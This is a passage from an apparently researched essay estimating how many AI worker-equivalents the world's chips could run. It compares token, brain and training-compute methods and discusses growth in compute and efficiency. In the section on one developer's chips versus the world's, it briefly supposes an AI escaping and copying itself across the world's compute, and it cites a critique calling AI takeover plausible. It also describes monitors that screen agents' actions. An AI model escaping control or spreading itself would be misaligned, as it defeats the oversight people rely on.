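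| Opus 4.7 examples, all tokens | 10 trillion tokens a day | 7–30 million tokens | 0.3–1.4 million |
| Opus 4.7 examples, price | 870,000 H100e | $7–30 | 1.4–6 million |

The most defensible range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 seems to be between one million and a little over ten million worker-equivalents. The price calculation and Epoch AI's updated median of 13 million both support this range. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million isn't far above it, but their figure for tokens per workday is the weakest in the table.

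### From one company to the world

The number of instances behind these workers depends on how fast each one runs. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second. At 50 tokens per second each, 4.4 million instances would be running at once, or about nine per H100e. DeepSeek ran 51 instances on each H800 at less than half that speed, so memory would probably allow nine unless the model was much larger or the texts were very long. The same total output would require 2.2 million instances at 100 tokens per second, or about 10 million at DeepSeek's speed.

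Epoch AI's ratio of seven million workers to 480,000 H100e is about 14.6 workers per H100e. Roughly 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so applying the ratio to all of them gives a rough ceiling of about 230 million workers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by then, though some of those chips were not yet installed.

Reaching 230 million human-equivalent workers would mean using every chip for inference. Nobody could train a new model or run experiments, and companies such as Meta would have to switch off the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. This upper limit also assumes that every chip could run a model like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI's do. The total is a little under a quarter of the world's knowledge workers, whose number Milkweed estimates at roughly 1 billion. Because the original estimate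 is uncertain, the corresponding 90% interval would run from 13 million to 10 billion.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, puts the worldwide total at only 6.8 million digital employees. It counts 3.6 million chips used for inference rather than 16 million chips in total, and puts each chip's output at about 190 tokens per second rather than 460. It also allots each digital employee 100 tokens per second around the clock, or 8.6 million tokens a day, about three times Epoch AI's implied figure. These assumptions account for the whole difference between the two estimates.

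The post's total is too low by its own definition of an employee, though. It describes an employee who works 40 hours a week, but its calculation from chips reserves capacity for all 168 hours of the week. Four employees could take turns on the same capacity, which would raise the total to nearly 29 million.

### How many agents are running now?

Companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI agents. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* specifies that this figure covers the company's most-used internal platform, so the full number is probably higher. The agents made more than a billion decisions during the month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds.

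Li and Bye convert agents to employees by comparing only hours worked. By that measure, 30,000 agents running around the clock would match about 126,000 full-time employees. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier developers had around 10,000 staff combined. Anthropic's agents clearly don't do twelve times the work of all those people.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, which equals roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

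These numbers are far smaller than the millions of instances in the capacity estimates. At nine instances per H100e, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 3,300 H100e, or 0.3% of its stock at the end of 2025. They may well need more. If each agent used as much computing power as OpenAI's research spending suggests, they would need about 560,000 H100e, nearly half of that stock. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because it treats API prices as the cost of the chips and because Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers and train new models.

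Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models already produce 19 trillion tokens a day, mostly in answer to people's questions. To employ 7 million digital workers, OpenAI would have to take that computing power away from its customers, unless those customers were paying for the work.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that current models can perform, so OpenAI couldn't replace 7 million employees even if it gave up all its other business. The estimate excludes physical work and also some computer work that models fail at.

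METR roughly measures what a model can do in software by how long a person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, reached at least 16 hours, about the most METR's tasks could measure. The best models can therefore do many tasks that take a person a whole day. But length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

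Models may also need more time and tokens for some kinds of work than for coding. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites OSWorld, a test in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks, and people completed 72.4%. But agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and a step late in a task can take three times as long as an early one. The post concludes that an agent is no faster than a person at this work. Because it predicts that an agent will do 10 to 100 times as much as a person when writing code or reports, a single figure for tokens per workday can't describe both kinds of work.

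### Failed runs and human supervision

A model sometimes fails even at tasks it can do. Suppose it succeeds on half its attempts, a failure takes as many tokens as a success, and telling the two apart takes no extra work. Each finished task then takes two attempts on average, so the estimate falls from 7 million workers to 3.5 million.

Errors reduce output more when tasks are long. If a day's work consists of eight one-hour steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time. An operator who started again after every failed day would get the output of about 3 million workers instead of 7 million. Checking the work after each step would avoid most of this loss, because the model would have to repeat only the step that failed. Automatic tests can check some software, but much other work needs a person to check it.

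People still often intervene in AI's work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, AI "leads" 26% of research and development, which, according to Mint, means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

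At the scale of these estimates, even light supervision would take many people. If each worker-equivalent needed only ten minutes of a person's attention per day, a figure chosen for illustration, one full-time supervisor could oversee 48 of them, and 7 million would need about 146,000 supervisors. The ratio among OpenAI's researchers is far lower, at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, although they also do work of their own.

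AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic's software screens every action its agents take, and Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person. But these systems screen for dangerous behaviour, so they can miss code that is harmless but wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review time has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code.

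## Why do other methods give very different numbers?

Every estimate of this kind divides an amount of compute by the amount one worker needs. Counting tokens is the most direct way to work out the second figure, but it only became possible once AI models were doing real work. Earlier forecasters based that figure on the human brain, or asked how many copies of a new model could run on the chips that had trained it. Their results range from under ten thousand workers to several billion.

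### Dividing compute by the brain

The brain method divides the available computing power by what a computer would need to match a human brain, commonly estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI applies this method to its estimate for OpenAI's inference chips, which is 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough for 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of around 50 million. Epoch AI's page on Jaime Sevilla, one of the authors, does summarize the result as "tens of millions of digital workers", so the remark may be left over from an earlier draft.

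The gap shrinks further when both numbers use the same unit. A worker-equivalent is one eight-hour workday per day, and the 116,000 brains run around the clock, so each brain counts as three workers. That makes about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's 7 million.

The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, so the whole brain would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. With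 OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day, his range gives between 3,500 and 35 million workers.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He puts the number of signals at no more than 10¹⁴ per second and allows 1 FLOP for each, because he thinks much of what a synapse does is simple logic. He would then cut the total, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain works wouldn't need to imitate its cells. He compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, an old game console that ran at 3 megahertz. Reproducing it exactly took a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times as fast, but programs that only played the games well ran on 25-megahertz machines.

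Some of Byrnes's critics estimate about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead. Davidad allows about 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, though he says his estimate would be much lower if it left out learning and memory and covered only running a brain. Another objection concerns memory bandwidth. If a chip had to read a weight for every synapse signal, a gaming card with the arithmetic speed Byrnes calls for would read them about 100 times too slowly. Byrnes replies that an adult brain probably stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which such a card could read 100 times a second. He bases this on a guess that a tenth of the cortex holds roughly as much information as a 2022 language model. His reply depends heavily on this one comparison, and he has some doubts about it himself.

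At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's chips would support 3.5 million workers, half of Epoch AI's figure. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the computation a language model uses isn't tied to the brain's. Carlsmith and Byrnes estimate how much computation some ideal program would need, while a real model's use depends on its size and how much it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 240,000 tokens per workday needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a day. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 600 times as much in eight hours, which is what the model would use to write 144 million tokens.

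The brain also does things that most office work doesn't require, such as keeping the body upright, and it keeps learning all day, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it runs. Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of program than a language model. His number is for that program, and it assumes that developers have had a few years to make it efficient.

Another problem with counting only arithmetic is that memory and software also determine how many agents a chip can serve. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. A forecaster who divided FLOP by a fixed rate for the human brain would have missed more than half of the increase.

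### What the training compute could run

The other method starts from the compute used to train the model. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run copies.

Let *N* be the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model takes about 2*N* FLOP per token. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much again. So each training token costs about 6*N*, and:

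**Training compute = 6 × N × D**

**Tokens the same compute could produce = (6 × N × D) / (2 × N) = 3 × D**

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its training compute was larger by the same factor.

Large open models from 2024 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The same compute could therefore produce 45 trillion tokens. At 240,000 tokens a day and 250 working days a year, a worker-year takes 60 million tokens, so the training compute would be enough for 750,000 worker-years. At the 2.7 million tokens per workday implied by Epoch AI's combined estimate, it would be enough for only 67,000.

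These figures are total amounts of work, so the number of workers running at once depends on how quickly the developer uses up that total. If training took 100 days and the developer then ran copies on the same chips for 100 days, the chips could support about 1.9 million workers at a time at the lower token count. The real number would be smaller, because chips run closer to their peak speed in training than when generating text.

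A single training run also uses only a small part of the capacity of a leading company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI processes 19 trillion tokens a day, a rate at which 45 trillion tokens take about two and a half days.

### Where Karnofsky's hundreds of millions come from

Karnofsky also started from training compute, but got several hundred million copies running for a year. In a footnote to his Cold Takes essay, he assumed that human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Because the copies never stop, that is about 1.4 billion worker-years of 2,000 hours each, almost 1,900 times the 750,000 from the calculation for a language model.

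Both numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when developers will be able to afford human-level AI. Cotra bases the computing power needed to run the AI on estimates for the brain. To estimate the computing power needed for training, she assumes that an AI with more parameters needs more examples to learn from. She also gives each example a *horizon*, which is how long the AI has to act before it finds out whether it did well. A longer horizon increases the computing power needed to train the AI, but not to run it afterward.

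The estimate of hundreds of millions of copies comes from an assumption about how much experience the AI needs. Training takes three times as much computing power as running for the same amount of experience, so the computing power for 300 million years of running time provides about 100 million years of training experience at human speed. By comparison, a person who thought at Epoch AI's 380 words per minute, without sleeping, would take 57,000 years to process 15 trillion tokens.

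As a smaller example, suppose a developer uses 10²⁹ FLOP over four months to train a model with 19 trillion parameters on 20 examples per parameter. That makes about 380 trillion examples, and a horizon of three triples the compute needed for each. If each finished copy runs through its parameters once a second, the same chips can run about 350 million copies for four months. If each copy instead produces tokens at Epoch AI's thinking speed, about eight a second, the number drops to roughly 40 million.

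Human learning suggests a far lower ratio. Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. If an AI learned as efficiently, the compute used to train it could run about 20 copies for a year. Byrnes mentions researcher Carl Shulman's explanation for the low ratio, which is that a brain as large as ours would benefit from millions of years of learning, but people don't live long enough to get it. Byrnes suspects this is only part of the answer and that the brain uses a different learning method. If he is right and developers find that method, Karnofsky's argument from training compute would fail, although the copies might then need little enough computing power to run on ordinary computers.

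Karnofsky's training run has been criticized too. According to a critique from the same year as his essay, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost $10 trillion at 2021 prices, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Cotra expected nobody to spend more than about $100 billion on a training run even in 2040. Prices have since fallen, and at $2 per H100e-hour and 30% of peak 8-bit performance, 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $1 trillion. At the same efficiency, the world's entire stock of AI chips, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), would need more than three years to finish the run. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who set his example around 2036, but his number is for a developer with far more compute than any has now.

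According to the critique, a company also probably couldn't use hundreds of millions of new workers. Someone would have to decide what they all do, and turning their research into products would take physical tests, regulatory approval and sales. Rivals would probably have similar AI within six months to two years. The critique still describes an AI takeover as plausible, but argues that it wouldn't require so many copies.

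Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the idea that a developer would train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances on the same cluster. If the instances are meant to improve AI, their experiments will need chips from the same stock. The magazine also expects cloud companies to use most of their new chips to serve customers.

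### What reinforcement learning changes

The figure of 3*D* is for a model that learns only by reading text. Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Writing each attempt takes 2*N* FLOP per token, and learning from it then takes up to 6*N* more. A token of practice can therefore take 8*N* FLOP, as much as writing four tokens after training.

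Reinforcement learning raises the number of copies that the training compute can run. If a developer uses as much compute for it as for the original training, the budget doubles from 45 to 90 trillion tokens and the 750,000 worker-years become 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it shifted its focus to this later stage of training, with a smaller model.

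Practice on long tasks also has something in common with Cotra's horizon, since the model may have to work for hours before it gets any feedback. Each workday of practice takes as much computing power as four workdays of running the finished model. To reach Karnofsky's total this way, a developer would have to give a model about 87 billion workdays of practice.

But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length, so they need more tokens for a day's work. An increase from 240,000 to 2.7 million tokens per workday would outweigh the doubled budget several times over.

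Tom Davidson, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, expects something similar of the first AI that can do everything people do. Developers may build it early by letting a weaker model use an enormous amount of computation on each task. He thinks the first AI workforce might then be smaller than the human one. The number of copies could rise quickly later, as better models need less computation for the same work.

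### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

Davidson also made one of the first estimates for a real model. He calculated that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that the model needed 10¹² FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and so reached 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. The parameters cancel out, as in the derivation above, and the tenfold growth comes from the data.

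Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, was more optimistic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected developers to be able to run many millions of human-level AIs, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards to run them at least ten times faster than humans. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay about the same as models improved, so the number of copies would grow as fast as the number of chips. GPT-4 already cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, and he expected more efficient methods to keep offsetting the larger size of new models.

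His estimate of the compute needed per token has been closer than Davidson's. Davidson's assumptions imply that GPT-5 has 5 trillion parameters, while Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters.

Aschenbrenner's conversion from tokens to people now looks far too generous, though. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day. At that speed, 100 million AIs running around the clock would produce 14 trillion tokens a day. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI was already producing more than that in 2025, but its models were not equivalent to 100 million human-level workers. Current models can't do much of what people do, and Epoch AI's combined estimate implies about 56 times as many tokens per workday as Aschenbrenner assumed.

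### The "Counting AGIs" estimates

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, compares several methods of estimating how many copies of an AGI its first developer could run. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can do on a computer. The essay focuses on this number because AI might stay at roughly human level for some years if progress stalled or governments stopped it.

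For a model trained around 2030, the results differ by a factor of almost a million:

- Keeping GPT-3's ratio of training compute to the cost of a token gives 7,800 to 90,000 AGIs.
- Dividing the developer's compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain gives 22 million.
- Estimating how fast 102 million H100e could run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 gives 20 to 225 million, or up to 750 million if chips make better use of their memory bandwidth.
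- Holding the cost of a token constant, as Aschenbrenner did, gives 6.1 billion.

The lowest result implicitly assumes that a model trained in 2030 will be trained on no more tokens than GPT-3 was in 2020. The method keeps GPT-3's ratio of 900 billion to 1, which is 3*D* for a model trained on 300 billion tokens. With 15 trillion tokens instead, the same method gives 390,000 to 4.5 million. The essay calls this the least appealing of its methods.

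The highest result has the opposite weakness. It comes from multiplying OpenAI's traffic in 2024, when ChatGPT mostly wrote short answers, by about 9,000, the expected growth in training runs. It also assumes that an AGI needs no more computing power per token than GPT-4 and that 13 tokens a second are enough to do a person's job.

The brain calculation uses the same method as Karnofsky's, but gives 22 million instead of his 300 million because the assumptions differ. Karnofsky assumed five times as much training compute and a tenth as much compute to run each brain. Those two differences alone would make his number more than 50 times as large, but he spread the compute over a year, while *Counting AGIs* assumes a 100-day training run.

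The essay also considers that an AI might need many more tokens than a person for the same work. At 100 times as many, the estimate from constant token costs drops from 6.1 billion to 61 million. (The formula printed for this adjustment would raise the number instead of lowering it, but the table of results has it the right way round.)

The essay averages all its estimates for every year, which gives 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. It then suggests multiplying by 24 to allow for AIs that don't sleep, several developers with AGI, and chips moved from training. The averages don't mean much because they mix estimates for years from the mid-2020s to the mid-2030s, and the larger one comes almost entirely from the billions that the constant-cost method predicts for the 2030s.

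### One developer's chips or the world's?

Byrnes objected that *Counting AGIs* measured the wrong stock of chips. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other cloud customer. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run AGI whoever won. Somebody might also steal the model, or the AI might escape and copy itself. In each case AGI would end up on most of the world's compute, so Byrnes would divide the whole stock, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

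The essay's authors replied that this could take a long time. They expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the world's compute and rival developers to compete for the rest. They thought a government that controlled an AGI would probably keep it on secure machines, and that an AI only just at human level would be less likely to escape than a much more capable one. Another participant in the discussion added that the company couldn't turn compute into revenue faster than its customers decided to spend.

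Byrnes accepted that there might be such a period but expected it to last only a few months. He also argued that most of the reasons given for a long one, such as a technical plateau or a shortage of new chips, would delay the next AI but not stop the existing one from spreading. That seems right. Contracts are a better argument for a delay, though they eventually expire.

The choice between counting one developer's computing power and counting the world's matters less than it may seem. The world had more than 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, about nine times OpenAI's 1.74 million. If all five of the largest American developers had AGI, they could use 6.1 million H100e, which covers a good part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* raises the possibility that the top developers will have a much larger share within a few years,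 which would bring the two answers closer together.

If the world's data-centre chips at the end of 2025 ran at the efficiency Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, Byrnes's rule gives about 36 million copies. Because these copies would run around the clock, they would do the work of about 108 million people. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the rule would give about 300 million copies.

Li and Bye also count chips worldwide, but they base their count on the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many GB300-class chips there could be. They estimate that this hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

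The estimates differ more because of how much computing power they assume each worker needs than because of which chips they choose. Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain alone spans a factor of 10,000. The table keeps each estimate in its own unit, so a copy that runs around the clock at human speed counts once, even though it does three eight-hour workdays each day.

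| Method | Compute assumed | Cost per worker or copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | about 2.7 million tokens per workday | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, brain | 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100,000 |
| Byrnes's brain rate, same chips | 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.2 million |
| Training compute, 15 trillion tokens of data | enough for 45 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens per workday | 750,000 for a year |
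| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 300 million for a year |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | developers' future inference chips | 100 tokens per minute | 100 million |
| *Counting AGIs*, GPT-3's ratio | one training run, about 2030 | 1.2–13 tokens per second | 7,800–90,000 |
| *Counting AGIs*, brain | one training run, 2030 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
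| *Counting AGIs*, chips | 102 million H100e, 2030 | 1.2–13 tokens per second | 20–225 million |
| *Counting AGIs*, constant token cost | OpenAI's 2024 traffic, scaled up to 2030 | 13 tokens per second | 6.1 billion |
| Dean | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | 500 words per second | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye | chips from memory shipped in 2025–2027 | one continuous session of a top model | tens to hundreds of millions of agents |

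## How fast could the number grow?

The number of worker-equivalents can grow if there are more AI chips, each chip is better, the same work takes fewer operations, or owners use more of their chips for inference. These changes multiply, so if the number of chips grew by 70% in a year, each chip became 40% faster and the work took half as many operations, the number of worker-equivalents would be almost five times as large, with the same share of chips used for inference.

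That calculation assumes the AI stays equally capable. A new model that needs ten times the computation for a day's work cuts the number of AI workers to a tenth, but its owner may still prefer it because it can do jobs that no number of older copies could. The number of workers at a fixed level of ability can therefore grow much faster than the number at the highest level available.

### More chips and better chips

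Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to enter service after sale, and about 12 million if they take two. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little because the last two years of shipments make up most of the total. The underlying estimates are uncertain by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

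The stock of computing power roughly tripled during 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

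These figures can be used to check the forecast Dean wrote for AI 2027 in April 2025. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of those were new. If the number added each year then grew 2.5 times a year, it would be 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, with a one-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
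| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (extrapolated) | 42 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 137 million (extrapolated) | 108 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's forecast has been quite accurate so far, partly because his overestimate of the starting stock offset his underestimate of growth. He thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and would roughly double that in a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had fewer than 7 million and tripled that number. His forecasts for 2026 and 2027 also look about right if chips take one quarter to install. If they take two, only about 33 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026 and 86 million a year later, so his forecasts would be somewhat too high.

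Dean attributes the growth to chips that improve by a factor of 1.35 per year and production that rises by a factor of 1.65 per year, for a combined 2.2. Spending data give a similar result. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, or about 1.4 times more each year. The hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.4 gives an annual growth factor of 2.4, close to the measured annual factor of 2.5.

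The number of chips and the power of each chip can grow at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, so the average chip shipped must have become about 20% more powerful in three months.

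The growth in H100e may even understate the growth in the number of instances, because H100e leaves out memory. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year, and their computing capacity by a factor of 3.3. This fits Li's finding that the capacity for running agents has recently grown faster than arithmetic capacity.

### How fast does the same work get cheaper?

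Estimates of efficiency gains vary far more than estimates of growth in chips. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 5 to 10 per year in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

A price can fall without any saving in computation, because the seller may accept less profit or use cheaper chips. Better chips already raise the count of H100e, so multiplying that count by the fall in prices counts the better chips twice. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* explains that Cottier's team measured the price per token. If the cheaper model needs more tokens to answer the same question, the cost of the answer falls by less than the price of a token.

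Gundlach and colleagues removed some of these effects by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and by adjusting for cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about 3.2-fold per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, considers this the most relevant estimate because it concerns the computation needed to run a model. But it rests on a few models released over about a year and a half, so he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency.

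The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.7-fold improvement per year. For image classifiers, it halved every nine months, or a 2.5-fold improvement per year.

The third estimate is only about 1.1 times per year. For it, Gundlach and others retrained old models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a gain of almost 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more as training runs grow. Only a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period was independent of scale, so a developer training a small model would have gained much less than one training a very large model. The result may not apply to the computing power needed to run a finished model.

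Tadepalli's combined estimate is that the computation needed for a piece of work falls by a factor of 2.5 per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Over three years, it would fall by a factor of about 3 at the low end and more than 400 at the high end.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expected much faster growth. They estimated that the number of AI instances the world can run at a given level of ability grows 25-fold each year. This assumes that each year the compute available for inference grows 2.5-fold and models become 10 times as efficient to run. They expected these trends to continue at least until AI matches human researchers. They also claimed that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This figure seems to come from comparing a 25-fold increase (a rise of 2,400%) with the growth of human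 research effort, which they put at less than 5% per year.

Their figure for compute agrees with the latest data on chips, but a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is above the top of Tadepalli's range. With his central estimate, the number of instances would grow about sixfold per year instead of 25-fold. With the 3.2-fold yearly gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, it would grow eightfold. Tenfold price drops have happened, but part of each drop probably came from better hardware or lower profit margins.

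### Why cheaper tokens may not mean more workers

Developers have used much of the saving for longer reasoning. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reproduces a chart from Nvidia in which the average number of tokens a model generates per question grows more than fivefold per year between 2023 and 2025. Reasoning models reached 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per question. If each token takes a fifth of the computing power it took a year earlier, but the model generates five times as many, the same chips can answer only as many questions as before, though the answers should be better.

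Agents increase the number of tokens further. An agent takes 20 to 100 turns per task, according to a conference talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. The speaker also showed that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. Both can be true because the turn count describes what people do with the newest models, while the falling cost applies to last year's work.

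Owners have a good reason to spend the saving on quality rather than on more copies. If a model can't find a bug, ten copies of it may all fail, while one copy that reasons ten times as long may succeed. Running more copies can also improve quality, because an owner can give ten copies the same problem and keep the best answer, but this uses ten instances to complete one worker's task.

Tadepalli's definition of efficiency has the same ambiguity. In his model, doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency, just like doing it with less computing power. This is convenient for measuring total research output, but some of the gain may not increase the number of workers.

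Spending at OpenAI shows how quickly people can use up the savings from cheaper tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that worldwide demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published its analysis in May, even though the cost of a token had recently fallen.

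### Train once, deploy many

More computing power also allows developers to train models that are cheaper to run. A company can spread the cost of training a model over every copy, whereas it has to train each new employee separately. Epoch AI calls this property of AI "train once, deploy many". It allows a company to spend far more on training a model than anyone could afford to spend on training a person.

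Developers can trade computing power used in training against computing power used in running a model. They can train a small model on more data than would be most efficient for training alone, or teach it to imitate a larger model's answers, a technique known as *distillation*. Both methods take more computing power in training but leave a model that needs less to run. Letting a model reason at length or try a problem several times takes more computing power when the model runs, but less in training.

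Epoch AI turns this into a formula. Let *T* be the computing power spent on training and *I* the computing power spent on running the model. Suppose first that doubling *I* doubles the output, because the owner can run twice as many copies. Suppose also that a developer who trains with *x* times as much compute can get the same output with *xᶜ* times less compute for running. Then:

**Output is proportional to I × Tᶜ**

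Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. At that value, training with ten times as much compute cuts the compute needed for each unit of work to a tenth.

For example, a developer might use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and the same amount to run it. Doubling only the compute for running the model doubles output, since there are twice as many copies. Doubling only the training compute also doubles output, because each unit of work then needs half as much computation. Doubling both doubles total compute and quadruples output.

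This can't continue forever. Epoch AI notes that the trade-off usually works only over a few factors of ten, and that past some point more training doesn't help with a given task. Also, no model can write an original token with less than about one operation. The argument holds as long as developers increase both kinds of spending together and haven't reached these limits.

Real gains seem to be smaller than the formula suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows about 4.5-fold per year. If *c* were 1 and all the extra training went into making models more efficient, the computation needed for a fixed task would fall 4.5-fold per year even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell only 3.2-fold per year with new inventions included. Developers probably used much of the extra training to make models more capable rather than more efficient,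 or *c* may be lower than 1.

The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed amount of compute. If *c* is 1, output is highest when a developer uses half of it for training and half for running models. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and inference in 2025 looks similar, but partly by coincidence, because final training runs account for only a minority of research spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work.

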